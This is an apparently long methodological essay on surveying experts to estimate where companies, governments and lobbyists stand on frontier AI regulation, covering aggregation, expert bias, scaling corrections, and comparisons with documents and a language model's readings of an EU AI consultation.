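In *General-Purpose AI regulation*, Palaskas studied how the Parliament shaped the Act's rules for general-purpose models, using documents, a structured survey of people involved, and interviews with members, staff and civil society representatives. According to the preliminary findings, the Parliament was responsible for the definition of general-purpose AI and for new provisions on it. The study shows what one institution achieved but has no scale for comparing it with the companies it was regulating.

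Two older projects show that the DEU method can include lobbyists. INTEREURO's researchers interviewed 70 policy experts about lobbying of the European Commission between 2008 and 2010. The project has positions for governments, EU institutions and more than 1,000 non-state actors, most of which appear on only a few laws. NDEU covers how national governments dealt with domestic interest groups before going to Brussels. INTEREURO is probably the better model for frontier AI because it places lobbyists and lawmakers on the same scale.

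### Should the experts talk to each other?

Chapel Hill experts answer alone, and DEU experts talk only to the interviewer. Other methods let experts learn from one another before they settle on a number.

In a Delphi study, experts answer an anonymous questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own, usually over several rounds. The classic version aims at consensus, but the Policy Delphi that Ojanen and colleagues ran on European AI governance did not. They also departed from the classic design by giving the panel only general findings from the first round and letting new people join in the second. These changes suited a study of policy ideas, but they mean we can't tell from the results whether experts improve by revising. Only 12 of the 22 people who answered the first questionnaire answered the second.

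Researchers have also used Delphi to estimate where actors stand. Gemenis, Mendez and Wheatley, in *The reliability and validity of the iterative expert survey approach*, describe how it supplied party positions for EUvox, a website that helped voters compare parties before the 2014 European elections. The exercise covered more than 230 parties, so the number of actors in AI policy is no obstacle.

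The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) also has the experts talk to each other. Each expert first studies the question and gives a private answer, usually a best guess with the lowest and highest plausible values. The group then sees the anonymised answers and discusses them with a facilitator, who tries to draw out evidence and clear up different readings of the question without pushing for agreement. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the researchers combine the second estimates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use the protocol in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to estimate quantities such as how often an AI-assisted cyberattack would succeed.

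Discussion helps experts place an actor most when they hold different evidence. Suppose ten experts are placing Company A, whose real preference is 30. Six heard the chief executive's speech and answer 50. Four have seen what the company's lobbyists are asking for and answer 30. The average of their independent answers is 42, which is not any expert's view. If the four explain what they saw, the others may move to 30. Or the group may discover that the six were reporting the company's stated position and the four its underlying preference. In that case nobody was wrong, and the researcher needs to ask about each separately.

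The same meeting could just as easily make things worse. If the four learned about the lobbying in confidence, they can't mention it in front of a competitor's consultant. They sit quietly while six people agree with each other, and one or two of them may start to doubt what they saw. In a field this small, participants will also recognise one another's arguments even without names attached, and someone who works with an actor has a reason to overstate or understate its position. Forecasting groups have some protection because the event eventually shows who was right. The final law is a compromise and doesn't show what each party wanted, so a group judging positions can become confident in a wrong answer and never find out.

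Researchers should first collect each expert's answer privately and keep it, even if the expert later revises it. The experts can then discuss what the question means and what evidence is public before answering privately again. Publishing both sets of answers lets readers see how much the discussion moved people. Convergence is a good sign if it happened because someone produced a document, but not if people moved to the view of the most senior person present. Written Delphi rounds are safer when participants know each other or work for rivals.

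### Who counts as an expert, and who declines

The Chapel Hill researchers invite academics who specialise in parties and European integration, a field with specialists in every country. Frontier AI policy has no comparable pool of academics. The people who know where the actors stand include congressional staff, agency officials, lobbyists, reporters, think-tank analysts and a few academics. Technical knowledge of AI is a poor qualification by itself, because a machine-learning professor may know exactly what a safety test can detect but not what the Commerce Department would accept.

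A better test is whether someone can give evidence of where this actor stands on this issue. Few people could do so for every actor on a list, so experts should rate only those they know, much as Chapel Hill respondents rate only their own country's parties. A Brussels specialist could rate the Commission and leave the Senate blank. The drawback is that different experts then rate different actors, so a gap between two companies' scores could come partly from differences between the experts who rated them. Some overlap between the groups is necessary so that researchers can check whether one group tends to give higher scores.

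The best-informed people usually have ties to the actors, and excluding everyone with a tie would leave mainly people who have read the same public documents. It is more practical to let lobbyists rate every actor, but to report separately the ratings they give their own employers, clients and funders. Unlike Mapping AI's weighted averages, this keeps what an actor says about itself apart from what outsiders see.

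Many of the people invited won't answer. About a third of the 1,044 experts the Chapel Hill team contacted in 2010 responded, and in 2019 it was 421 of 1,803, or 23.3%. Coverage is very thin in some countries, which the averages across countries don't show. In 2010 the number of experts ranged from 6 in Portugal to 23 in Romania, and in 2019 only two people each completed the survey for Luxembourg and Cyprus. By 2024 the team had to leave Luxembourg out. The environmental survey's researchers removed Latvia, Slovenia and Portugal from the expert-level data because so few people there had replied.

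At the 2019 response rate, a researcher would need to invite about 52 people who know a company's lobbying well to get 12 answers about it. For many AI actors, there may not be 52 such people. The researcher would then have to rely more on personal contact, as the DEU team does, and accept a smaller panel.

A low response rate does less harm if the people who decline resemble those who answer, but in AI policy they probably don't. Company staff sign confidentiality agreements, and officials may be forbidden to comment on a live bill. The public servant who declined most of Mackenzie and colleagues' questions was the sort of person a placement survey needs. If the missing experts are the ones who know what companies say behind closed doors, the survey will lean towards what companies say in public, and a bigger sample of outsiders won't correct that. Researchers should at least report how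 many people from each sector they invited and how many replied.

### "No position" and "I don't know"

An expert who leaves a question blank might mean that the actor hasn't decided, that its leaders disagree, that it is keeping its view vague, or that the expert doesn't know. On a 0-to-100 scale, experts are tempted to click 50 in all four cases. But 50 on the testing scale stands for a specific and fairly strict policy, so clicking it records the actor as supporting a law.

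Requiring an answer from experts who don't know an actor's position can badly distort the average. Suppose a survey on the same testing scale includes a chip supplier. Of 12 experts, four know that it wants a rule at about 20. The other eight don't know, but the form requires a number, so they choose 50. The average is 40, the same as the Government's position, and anyone planning a coalition would wrongly count the supplier as the Government's closest ally.

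Each of the four cases needs its own answer because each means something different to a forecaster. An undecided actor isn't pushing the decision in any direction yet and might still be persuaded. A divided one could end up on either side. "I don't know" describes only the expert, so researchers should leave it out of the average and publish how many experts chose it. If most of the panel doesn't know where an actor stands, that is also a finding, particularly for a company with a large lobbying budget. Chapel Hill's questions on division and blur cover some of these cases, but they make the questionnaire longer. For AI actors, tick-boxes next to the scale would collect most of the same information.

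### One question in full

Here is how the testing question might look for Company A. The original scale has three options, and this version adds two more, at 25 and 75.

> The issue is outside testing of frontier AI models before release. Please answer about the leadership of Company A as of 1 November 2026. We want to know where the company stands, not what you think the rule should be.
>
> 0 = No legal duty to test.
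> 25 = Companies must tell the government what tests they ran, but need not run any.
> 50 = Outside testing is mandatory and the results are public.
> 75 = Same as 50, and the government can also suspend a released model that fails.
> 100 = No release without a government licence.
>
> 1. Which point on this scale did Company A say it favoured, in public or in talks with lawmakers? Give any number from 0 to 100, or tick one: it had taken no position; its leaders were divided; it was deliberately vague; I don't know. If its public and private statements differed, give both numbers.
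> 2. What are the lowest and highest numbers you would find believable for question 1?
> 3. If Company A alone could decide the rule, which point would it choose? Give a number, or tick "I don't know".
> 4. If Company A had 100 units of effort to divide among all the bills it cares about this year, how many would it put into this issue?
> 5. What is your main evidence for your answer to question 1? Name the statement, document, meeting or action, and give its date. If it is confidential, say only that.
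> 6. Do you work for, advise or receive money from Company A, or from an organisation that has taken a side on this issue?

Questions 1 and 3 separate the stated position from the underlying preference. An expert who knows about both the speech and the lobbying could answer question 1 with 50 in public and 30 in private, and question 3 with 30. Question 4 sets a budget because an actor with 100 units can't spend 80 on each of five bills. Researchers would ask only once what happens if no law passes, since the answer is the same for every actor.

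The spacing of the options is the weakest part of this scale. Putting the power to suspend a model at 75 assumes that it lies halfway between published results and a licence. If companies think a suspension would ruin them as surely as a refused licence, it belongs nearer 95. A survey team could settle this by first holding a few DEU-style interviews, in which people close to the negotiations space the options by political distance, and then sending the finished scale to a larger panel.

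The other problem is length. With five actors and three issues, an expert who knew them all would fill in the form 15 times. At three minutes each, that would take 45 minutes, which is much shorter than a DEU interview but far longer than most busy people will spend on an online survey. Dropping question 2 would save some time, but without the ranges nobody could tell a confident estimate of 30 from a guess.

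## What should be done when experts disagree?

Suppose nine experts fill in that form and place Company A at 20, 25, 25, 30, 30, 30, 35, 80 and 85. The mean is 40 and the median is 30. Seven experts think the company would accept little more than a duty to tell the government about its tests. The other two think it would let the government suspend a released model that fails. No expert gave an answer between 35 and 80, so a campaigner who took the company a draft at 40 would be relying on a position that none of them had reported.

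The right summary depends on why the two experts differ from the seven. The two may have information that the seven lack. Perhaps the company's chief lobbyist told them last week that the company would accept suspensions in return for a federal override of state laws. In that case the two may be right and the seven out of date, and the researcher should circulate the evidence and ask everyone again in private.

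The experts may also agree about the company but use the scale differently, a problem that survey researchers call differential item functioning. An expert might read the scale backwards, taking 100 to mean complete freedom for companies, and so record a position of 20 as 80. More often, one expert is stricter than another about what deserves a 50.

The company's position may also be ambiguous. If it has endorsed "licensing for the most dangerous models", one expert might read that as support for licences, while another might note that no current model would need one. All nine experts could know the same facts and still give these answers.

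Finally, the two may be biased. They might be consultants who want lawmakers to think well of Company A, or campaigners who want to claim it as an ally.

The form provides some clues about why experts disagree. Someone who has read the scale backwards will also put the Trade Association near 90 and the Campaign Group near 10. If experts on both sides cite the same statement as their main evidence, the company's position is probably ambiguous, and if they cite different meetings, they probably have different information. Answers to the question about employers and funders show who has a motive for bias, but not whether they acted on it.

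### Experts' politics and their employers

Political scientists have worried for decades that experts' own politics affect where they place parties. Ian Budge warned in 2000 that nobody knew whether experts applied the same criteria when they placed parties from left to right. *Experts' political preferences and their impact on ideological bias* (Curini, 2010) estimated the political views of respondents to a large survey by Kenneth Benoit and Michael Laver, then checked whether those views affected their placements. It found evidence of bias on the general left-right scale in almost 16% of cases, especially for right-wing parties. On more specific policy questions, the bias was negligible.

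The 16% is how often bias appeared, not how large it was. The best evidence on its size comes from *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions* (de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 666 experts' placements of parties in 48 countries. Right-wing experts tended to place parties slightly further left than left-wing experts did. The predicted difference between experts at opposite ends of the spectrum was 0.15 on a scale where the parties ran from −1.87 to 1.87. That is about 4 points on a 0-to-100 scale, far less than the gap between the two groups of experts on Company A.

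Bias in AI policy may not be as small. Most experts who estimate political parties' positions are academics whom the parties don't pay, but many AI policy experts work for or take money from the actors whose positions they would be estimating. No study seems to have measured how far experts shift their estimates of a funder's position. Specific questions probably reduce ideological bias because they leave less room for impressions, but they might not help much with this bias, since a company's lobbyist knows the answer and may have a reason not to give it.

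There is some evidence that AI experts' opinions differ by employer. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether catastrophic risks from AI were overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Safety researchers made up only about a tenth of the sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. The survey also measured the experts' own opinions, and someone who thinks the risks are overstated could still report accurately that Anthropic wants mandatory testing.

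It is better to calculate the results with and without the experts who have ties to a company than to subtract a fixed amount for the company's influence, because that influence could push answers in either direction. Company A's consultant might place it higher on the scale to make it look responsible, or lower to convince lawmakers that it will fight any strict bill. If the experts who answered 80 and 85 are both consultants to Company A, removing them lowers the mean from 40 to about 28 and leaves the median at 30. The researcher can then report 30 without deciding whether the consultants were honest. The median stops being reliable when most of the experts have ties. If five of the nine worked for Company A and all answered above 70, the median would be one of their answers.

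A bias that nearly all the experts share is even harder to detect. If the same philanthropy funded eight of the nine experts, comparing their answers would reveal almost nothing about any bias from that funding. The main protection is to recruit people whose interests conflict, such as a trade association's lawyer and a union's lobbyist, so that their biases at least differ.

### Mean or median?

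Most expert surveys report the mean. Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin (2018), in *When Experts Disagree*, argue that this pulls actors' estimated positions towards the centre, partly because the scale has ends. Suppose three experts place the Trade Association, whose true position is 10. One is right, one is 20 points too high and one is 20 points too low. The expert who is too low would have to answer −10, but the scale stops at 0, so the answers are 0, 10 and 30, and their mean is 13.3. If 3,000 experts made errors in the same proportions, the mean would still be 13.3. The median is 10 in both cases. Experts who know little and choose a position near the middle to be safe make the pull stronger.

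Lindstädt and colleagues tested ways of combining experts' answers by simulating surveys in which they knew the truth. They drew 100 true positions at random between 0 and 10. Each simulated expert reported every position with a personal shift (placing everyone too high or too low), a personal stretch (exaggerating or shrinking the distances between actors) and some random error. The researchers rounded the answers, cut them off at 0 and 10, and compared the mean, median and mode (the most common answer) with the truth. They did this 1,000 times for panels of 5, 10, 15 and 20 experts. Larger panels made the mean less noisy but didn't reduce its bias. The median came very close to the truth at every panel size. The mode did best with 15 experts and overshot with 20.

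In a second simulation, some experts saw some of the extreme parties in mirror image, so a party at 8 looked to them like a party at 2. All three summaries then had some bias, and the mean had the most. In a real survey, Chapel Hill's experts split in a similar way over the economic policy of France's Front National. Most placed it either around 2 to 3 or around 8 to 10, perhaps because some were thinking of its support for state intervention and others of its place on the far right. The mean score was centre-right, where the fewest experts had put the party.

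The choice of summary statistic also affects comparisons. In the Chapel Hill surveys from 1999 to 2010, replacing the mean with the median or the mode changed the order of the parties in 20% to 50% of countries, depending on the year and the subject. In the invented example, the mean puts Company A level with the Government at 40, while the median puts it 10 points below the Government.

The choice between the mean, median and mode of experts' answers can also change the result of a study that uses them. Lindstädt and colleagues repeated an analysis by James Adams, Lawrence Ezrow and Zeynep Somer-Topcu, who had found that when experts saw a party change its position on European integration, voters tended to see the change as well. The estimated effect was 0.263 with the mean, 0.150 with the median and 0.107 with the mode, and the last two were not statistically distinguishable from zero.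 However, for the median and mode, the researchers also resampled the experts' answers to allow for their disagreement, which adds noise and can shrink an effect by itself. Lindstädt and colleagues conclude that expert disagreement was responsible for part of the original finding, not that the finding was wrong.

Researchers should not always use the median. Marquardt and Pemstein (2021), in *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys*, ran simulations with several assumptions about how experts make mistakes, and the median did poorly under most of them. When experts made only small errors, the mean did about as well as much more complicated methods.

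The teams probably disagree because they simulated different kinds of error. The median ignores how far away the outlying answers are, which helps if those answers are mistakes. If the errors are small and follow a bell curve around the truth, those distances are useful information, and the median needs about 57% more experts than the mean to be equally precise. The median is also unstable when a panel splits nearly in half. Suppose the nine answers were 25, 25, 30, 30, 30, 80, 80, 85 and 85. The median is 30. If one of the experts at 30 moves to 80, the median jumps to 80, while the mean rises only from 52 to 58.

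For a small panel, researchers might as well calculate both. If the two are a few points apart, it hardly matters which one to report. A gap of 10 points, as with Company A, is a reason to look at the individual answers.

### Correcting for how experts read the scale

If experts disagree because they use the scale differently, researchers can measure the difference by having everyone rate the same invented actors, described in short texts called anchoring vignettes. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey's vignettes include a Party A that wants the government to redistribute wealth and regulate business, and a Party B that "believes in small government". Since all the experts read the same text, a gap between their placements of Party A can't come from differences in what they know about a real party.

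A survey on AI testing could describe three invented firms. Firm X accepts mandatory testing if only the government sees the results. Firm Y wants the results published and companies fined for skipping tests. Firm Z wants licences, but only for the largest models. The descriptions are written to fall between the labelled points on the scale, because if a firm matched a label, an expert could just copy that label's number.

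Suppose the three firms are really at 40, 60 and 90, and one expert places them at 25, 55 and 100. She has the order right but exaggerates the distances. She puts Firm X and Firm Y 30 points apart instead of 20, so her stretch is 1.5. Multiplying Firm X's real position by 1.5 gives 60, but she answered 25, so her shift is −35. If she then places Company A at 10, the researcher adds 35 and divides by 1.5 to get 30, which can be compared with other experts' corrected answers.

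Aldrich-McKelvey scaling, named after the political scientists John Aldrich and Richard McKelvey, does this for all the experts at once:

> placement = shift + stretch × true position + error

Each expert has one shift and one stretch, and each actor has one true position. A computer looks for the values that best fit all the placements. The researcher doesn't need to know exactly where the vignettes stand; De la Cerda and colleagues fixed only the left-wing and right-wing parties within narrow limits and estimated everything else.

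The correction made little difference to parties' scores on the economic left-right scale. Corrected and uncorrected scores correlated at 0.992, and the typical party moved by about 2 points out of 100, although one moved by almost 10. North American experts tended to place parties too far left and Latin American experts too far right. *Anchoring the Experts* (Bakker, Edwards and colleagues, 2014), an earlier test within Europe, also found only limited differences between countries. But left and right are familiar ideas, and political scientists learn them in much the same way everywhere. Lobbyists, reporters and congressional staff have no shared training in what counts as strict AI regulation, so the corrections for an AI panel would probably be larger.

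The method works only if each expert applies the same shift and stretch to every actor. An expert who is generous to her clients and strict about everybody else doesn't do this, so the scaling won't remove an employer's influence. The method also needs at least three placements from each expert, because some combination of shift and stretch will fit any two perfectly. De la Cerda and colleagues excluded people with fewer than three placements, as well as eight who had put the vignettes in the wrong order. The original version of the method also discards anyone who leaves an actor blank, which could eliminate most of a panel of AI policy experts. Newer Bayesian versions can use incomplete answers.

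### A model that also estimates reliability

Aldrich-McKelvey scaling corrects for differences in how experts use the scale, but experts also differ in accuracy. Item response models, which come from exam scoring, can estimate both differences. *IRT models for expert-coded panel data* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2017) applies them to Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project in which thousands of experts rate countries' political institutions by choosing from a few ordered options.

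In these models, each country, or each actor in an AI survey, has a hidden true position, *z*. An expert perceives it with some error. She also has personal cut-offs that separate one option from the next, and she ticks the option whose cut-offs her perception falls between. The probability that she ticks option *k* is:

> Pr(answer = k) = Φ(cₖ − b × z) − Φ(cₖ₋₁ − b × z)

Here cₖ is her cut-off between option *k* and the next one up, *b* is her reliability, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose the options are the testing scale's five points and an actor stands at *z* = 0. If an expert's cut-offs on either side of "50" are −0.5 and 0.5, the probability that she ticks it is 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38. A more demanding expert, whose cut-offs are all higher by 1, has −0.5 and 0.5 on either side of "25", so he ticks "25" with the same probability, though neither expert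 is wrong about the actor. If he also marks other actors lower than she does, the computer will attribute the gap to his cut-offs. If an expert's *b* is close to zero, her answers hardly depend on where the actor stands, so they get very little weight.

Marquardt and Pemstein found in simulations that models estimating each expert's reliability beat simple averages when experts differed in reliability and in how they read the scale. When the experts didn't differ, the models did about as well as averages. In the V-Dem data, one expert on Russia disagreed with all the others by rating the Stalinist period as the country's freest from political killings, and the models that estimated reliability reduced that expert's influence.

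That was presumably the right result for Stalin's Russia, but it could be the wrong one for an AI company. The model works only if the average expert is unbiased after adjusting for differences in how experts use the scale, so it treats a minority that repeatedly departs from the general pattern as unreliable. The two experts who put Company A at 80 and 85 may be the only ones who talk to its lobbyists, while the other seven rely on newspapers. If those two also know things about Company B that the others don't, their answers will look erratic and the model will give more weight to the other seven. Marquardt and Pemstein recommend choosing experts who are unlikely to be biased, or whose biases differ, and admit that this is hard to do and hard to check.

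The model also needs much more data than a small survey provides. With five answer options, it has five unknowns for each expert, which are four cut-offs and a reliability. If nine experts rate five actors and no vignettes, they give 45 answers, but there are 50 unknowns, 45 for the experts and five for the actors' positions. Recruiting more experts doesn't help, because each one adds five answers and five unknowns. Adding three vignettes would give 72 answers for 53 unknowns, which is possible but leaves little margin. Aldrich-McKelvey scaling would have only 26 unknowns with the same data.

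Statisticians address this with hierarchical models, which assume that experts from the same group have similar cut-offs and so use one expert's answers to help make the estimates for another. An AI policy survey might group experts by whether they work in Washington or Brussels. In Marquardt and Pemstein's 2021 simulations, the hierarchical versions of both methods did well and most of the non-hierarchical ones did poorly.

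Even V-Dem, which has about five experts for each country and year, has had trouble with sparse data. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version that pulled countries' scores towards the middle when few of their experts had rated other countries. The Netherlands' score for freedom from political killings dropped in 2013 and 2014, even though this was the only period in which all its raters agreed that there were none. The model now starts from the experts' average and moves away from it where there is enough evidence. With nine experts rating a single AI issue, the result would often be close to that average, so the model would hardly be worth the trouble.

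### Giving better experts more weight

Another approach is to test the experts first. In the method that Roger Cooke developed for risk analysis, experts answer questions whose answers the researcher already knows, giving a best guess and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Suppose there are ten test questions. If the truth always falls inside an expert's range, five times above the best guess and five times below, the expert scores about 0.55. If it falls outside the range six times, three times on each side, and the other four split evenly around the best guess, the expert scores about 0.002.

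Cooke multiplies the calibration score by another that rewards narrow ranges, so that nobody can do well by answering "0 to 100" every time. If the two experts' ranges are equally narrow, the better-calibrated one counts about 300 times as much. The panel's answer is then almost entirely that expert's, which is fine if ten questions are enough to identify the best expert and if skill at those questions carries over to the real ones. For AI policy, the test questions would have to be about known past events, and an expert on last year's votes might know nothing about this month's private negotiations.

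Selecting experts more carefully at the start may help more than weighting their answers afterwards. *Extracting Wisdom from Experts and Small Crowds* (Maestas, Buttice and Stone, 2014) compared three surveys that asked similar questions about political candidates. Screening people for expertise worked better than weighting their answers, and a modest increase in the number of people improved the results more than individual expertise did. Researchers surveying experts on AI policy may not be able to find many more people, but they can ask each prospective panelist for one piece of evidence about an actor's position before inviting them.

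### Agreement doesn't prove accuracy

Experts tend to agree most about issues that matter to the actor. Dorussen, Lenz and Blavoukos (2005), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Expert Interviews*, examined 2003 interviews about what European governments and EU institutions wanted from the draft EU constitution. Among the 25 actors with at least two experts to compare, agreement was higher on the actor's key issues for 20, and much higher for 14. Governments have usually thought about their key issues and stated a position publicly. In AI policy, experts will probably agree more about what a company wants on pre-release testing than on the licensing of auditors, so a researcher shouldn't assume that a panel that did well on one will do well on the other.

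Poland was one of the exceptions. Its government had argued loudly about how many votes each country should have, yet the experts disagreed about its position. Dorussen and colleagues suggest that some experts took the government at its word while others thought it was bargaining. If so, the disagreement was a useful warning that Poland's public position might not have been what its government really wanted.

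High agreement can also be misleading. A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet shows when a majority is more reliable than its members. If nine independent experts each have a 60% chance of choosing the right one of two answers, the majority will be right 73% of the time, and with 25 experts it will be right 85% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, for example because they have all heard the same misleading speech, the majority will be right only 27% of the time with nine experts and 15% with 25. A reader who sees only how much the experts agree can't tell whether the majority is more or less reliable than its members.

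In the 2003 interviews, the interviewers picked a "leading" expert for each actor, the person they judged best informed. In Sweden and Portugal, the other experts agreed with one another more than with the leading expert. Dorussen and colleagues, who conducted those interviews themselves, still thought the leading expert had the best access, so the others may have agreed on the wrong positions. The researchers also mention a more worrying possibility, that the leading expert had misrepresented the government's position for strategic reasons.

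### When to publish the disagreement

If experts still divide into two groups after comparing their evidence, and the researcher has ruled out misreadings of the scale, the division probably reflects something real about the company. Its leaders may disagree, or it may be telling different people different things. Statistical corrections should not remove this division. Similarly, in a survey of more than 800 experts on 66 elections, *Can experts judge elections?* by Martínez i Coma and van Ham found that experts disagreed more about elections that were ideologically polarised or had less integrity.

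Publishing a mean with a margin of error isn't enough, because the margin shrinks as experts are added, even if they disagree just as much. For Company A, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 24 to 56 around the mean of 40. With 36 experts whose answers were in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 32 to 48, and only four of the 36 answers would fall inside it, all of them 35. The formula treats the experts as a random sample and estimates what the average expert thinks. As Lindstädt and colleagues point out, we can be certain of that and still be uncertain where the actor stands.

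The survey should publish all nine answers, with the median and the kind of evidence behind each group of answers. For example, seven experts placed the company between 20 and 35, mostly citing its lobbying on the current bill, and two placed it at 80 and 85, citing private talks with Senate staff. Readers in a small field could identify experts from their employers, so it is safer to leave out names and organisations and to report separately whether experts with ties to the company answered differently.

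A forecaster can then run the forecast with each position in turn. With Company A at 30, the simple average of the five invented actors is 48, slightly short of mandatory testing with published results. With Company A at 80, it is 58, somewhat beyond that policy. Placing the company at 40 gives 50, exactly at that policy, but this result follows from neither group's view of the company.

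## Can documents or language models replace the experts?

Nine experts couldn't settle where Company A stands, and most of them had probably read the same speeches and press releases. Reading those documents directly would be quicker, and a language model can do it in minutes. Political scientists have been comparing documents with experts for years, mostly to measure where political parties stand. Documents work well when the researcher wants an actor's stated position and the actor has written about that exact issue. Language models can do much of the reading, but the one direct test on AI policy went badly.

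### The case for documents

Documents are public, dated and cheap to use. Anyone can check a researcher's reading of them, but nobody can check an expert's memory of a private meeting in the same way. For example, a reader who doubts that OpenAI's June blueprint belongs near 50 on the testing scale can open it and see whether it includes a power to block releases.

Documents also let researchers separate what an actor says from what it does. *Crossvalidating data on party positioning on European integration* (Marks, Hooghe and colleagues, 2007) points out that experts judge a party by both, so their scores can't be used to study whether its behaviour follows from its preferences. Suppose an expert lowers Company A's score from 50 to 30 because of its lobbying. A match between the lobbying and the new score wouldn't show that the company acts on its preferences, because the score was already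 based partly on the lobbying.

The main weakness of documents is that the actor chooses what to write about. Political parties at least publish a manifesto before most national elections, but a quarter of the manifestos that Marks and colleagues used had fewer than about 1,100 words, and a fifth had three or fewer statements on European integration. AI companies have no equivalent. They publish policy papers when they choose, and they don't have to mention a particular issue, such as the licensing of auditors.

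### Four measures of the same parties

Marks and colleagues compared four measures of where 65 parties stood on European integration. In 1999, 116 academics placed the parties in an expert survey, and 13,549 voters did so in an election survey. Members of national parliaments and the European Parliament reported their own party's position in 1996, though on the narrower question of a common currency. The fourth measure came from party manifestos, in which coders marked statements as positive or negative about European integration. It was the number of positive statements divided by the total number of positive and negative ones.

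Marks and colleagues then used factor analysis, which estimates one hidden score per party that accounts for as much as possible of what the measures have in common. A measure's loading shows how closely it follows that hidden score, with 1 as a perfect match. The loading was 0.994 for the experts, 0.877 for the parliamentarians, 0.816 for the manifestos and 0.728 for the voters. They concluded that the expert survey was the most valid of the four.

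That conclusion depends on the four measures having different errors. Experts read manifestos and follow politicians' speeches, so their scores partly reflect the other measures. If experts knew nothing themselves and simply averaged the manifesto, parliamentarian and voter measures, their scores would follow the hidden score more closely than any of those three. The average might be a good estimate, because separate errors partly cancel out. But if a party had given everyone the same wrong impression, the experts would repeat it and still have a loading near 1.

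There is some evidence that the expert and manifesto measures share errors. When the researchers predicted each measure from the other three and treated the remainder as error, the errors of these two measures correlated at 0.38. Both did worst on parties at the ideological extremes, which may be harder to place.

Hooghe, Bakker and colleagues (2010), in *Reliability and Validity of the 2002 and 2006 Chapel Hill Expert Surveys*, worried that an expert survey might record a biased professional consensus. Among 72 West European parties, the Chapel Hill survey had a loading of 0.99 and a separate expert survey had 0.92, while two measures taken from manifestos had 0.60 and 0.65. The researchers considered a shared bias possible but implausible, partly because Chapel Hill and another survey with similar results had few experts in common.

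Different experts can still read the same newspapers, and in AI policy the same people tend to serve as the experts. Hooghe and colleagues note that placing a party takes specialised knowledge but not confidential knowledge, because parties want the public to know where they stand. A company negotiating over one clause of a bill often doesn't want the public to know its position.

### When documents and experts disagree

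The Flemish nationalist party Vlaams Blok opposed the Maastricht Treaty and described voting rights for EU citizens as a "deadly attack" on the Flemish character of many communities. Yet the coders marked no statements in its 1995 manifesto as negative about European integration, so the researchers' formula gave it the most pro-European score possible. Eight of nine experts placed it on the sceptical side. Marks and colleagues reread the manifesto and counted 1,037 words against European integration and 604 in favour. Other people could find the coders' mistake because the manifesto was still available to read.

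The 1998 manifesto of the PDS, the successor to East Germany's ruling party, was misleading for a different reason. The party was divided over Europe, and its moderates had drafted the manifesto. In it, 5.6% of statements were positive about European integration and 0.9% were negative, but 15 experts placed the party on the sceptical side, with an average score of 3.2 out of 7. A company's policy paper could mislead in the same way if its authors and its lobbyists disagreed.

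*How and why party position estimates from manifestos, expert, and party elite surveys diverge* (Ecker, Jenny and colleagues, 2022) compares expert and manifesto estimates of party positions with what politicians said about themselves. It averages the answers of members of parliament to surveys from 2007 and 2009, which drew about 2,500 responses. Its measure of agreement, concordance, is stricter than an ordinary correlation. If politicians place three parties at 20, 50 and 80 and manifesto estimates put them at 40, 50 and 60, the correlation is 1, but the concordance is only 0.6 because the manifesto estimates are closer together.

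On the left-right scale, concordance with the politicians was 0.87 for experts and 0.36 for manifestos. The manifestos made parties at both ends look more moderate than their own members did. Ecker and colleagues suggest this is because parties write manifestos to win votes, while politicians answering an anonymous survey have less reason to be strategic. Coding errors could produce the same pattern, just as experts' errors near the ends of a scale pull a mean towards the centre.

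On European integration, neither experts (0.60) nor manifestos (0.56) did clearly better. This comparison used manifestos written for European elections, whereas Marks and colleagues had used national ones. That probably helped the manifestos, and it suggests that a company's comments on a particular bill will be a better guide than its general principles. Old documents are a poor substitute. When a party's manifesto was missing and its left-right score had to be estimated, the score was about 12 points out of 100 further from the politicians' answers.

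Ecker and colleagues also found that expert scores were closer to the politicians' when the experts agreed more, but not when there were more experts. So agreement among experts is at least some evidence that their scores for parties are accurate.

### What ministers say on camera

Speeches made during a negotiation are closer to the decision than a manifesto is. The Council of the EU films many of its debates on new laws and puts the videos online. For *Public deliberations in the Council of the European Union* (Wratil and Hobolt, 2019), coders watched debates on 17 proposals that the DEU interviewers had also covered and placed governments on the same 0-to-100 scales that the DEU experts had used. Videos have an advantage over interviews because an expert who already knows the outcome may infer from it what a government wanted.

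The placements coded from the videos correlated at 0.60 with the experts' placements and differed from them by 23 points on average, across 209 placements on 26 issues. On the testing scale, that is nearly the distance between a duty to publish test results and a duty to tell only the government about them. The correlation rose to 0.78 when the debate took place within a year of the proposal and the issue mattered a lot to the government. This suggests that some of the gap arose because governments had changed their positions between the two measurements, although experts and coders may also find important issues easier to judge.

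The coders found 31 of the experts' 50 disputed issues in the filmed debates. They needed the experts' list of issues and scales before they could place anyone, so the videos were an easy source of positions only after the interviews had established what the governments were arguing about.

### A language model reads the AI consultation

Language models can read every submission to a public consultation with little human effort. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) tested whether a model's scores match what the respondents report about themselves, using 857 submissions to the European Commission's consultation on regulating AI from three rounds between February 2020 and April 2021. In 348 cases, the respondent had both written free text and answered survey questions about safety, rights and the need for AI decisions to be explainable. Most of these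 respondents were organisations, but 26 were individual EU citizens.

The researchers had Qwen3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, score each text from 0 to 5 on the three concerns, and repeated the exercise five times.

| Concern | Agreement among the five readings | Correlation with survey answers | Average difference from survey answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.995 | 0.029 | 1.98 |
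| Rights | 0.996 | 0.176 | 1.79 |
| Explainability | 0.994 | 0.097 | 2.15 |

The five readings were almost identical but barely correlated with the survey answers. Respondents whose texts scored high for safety were hardly more likely than others to report strong concern about it. The scores for rights matched the survey answers a little better, but they correlated nearly as well with answers on explainability (0.162) as with answers on rights. The scores may reflect how much concern a text expressed in general.

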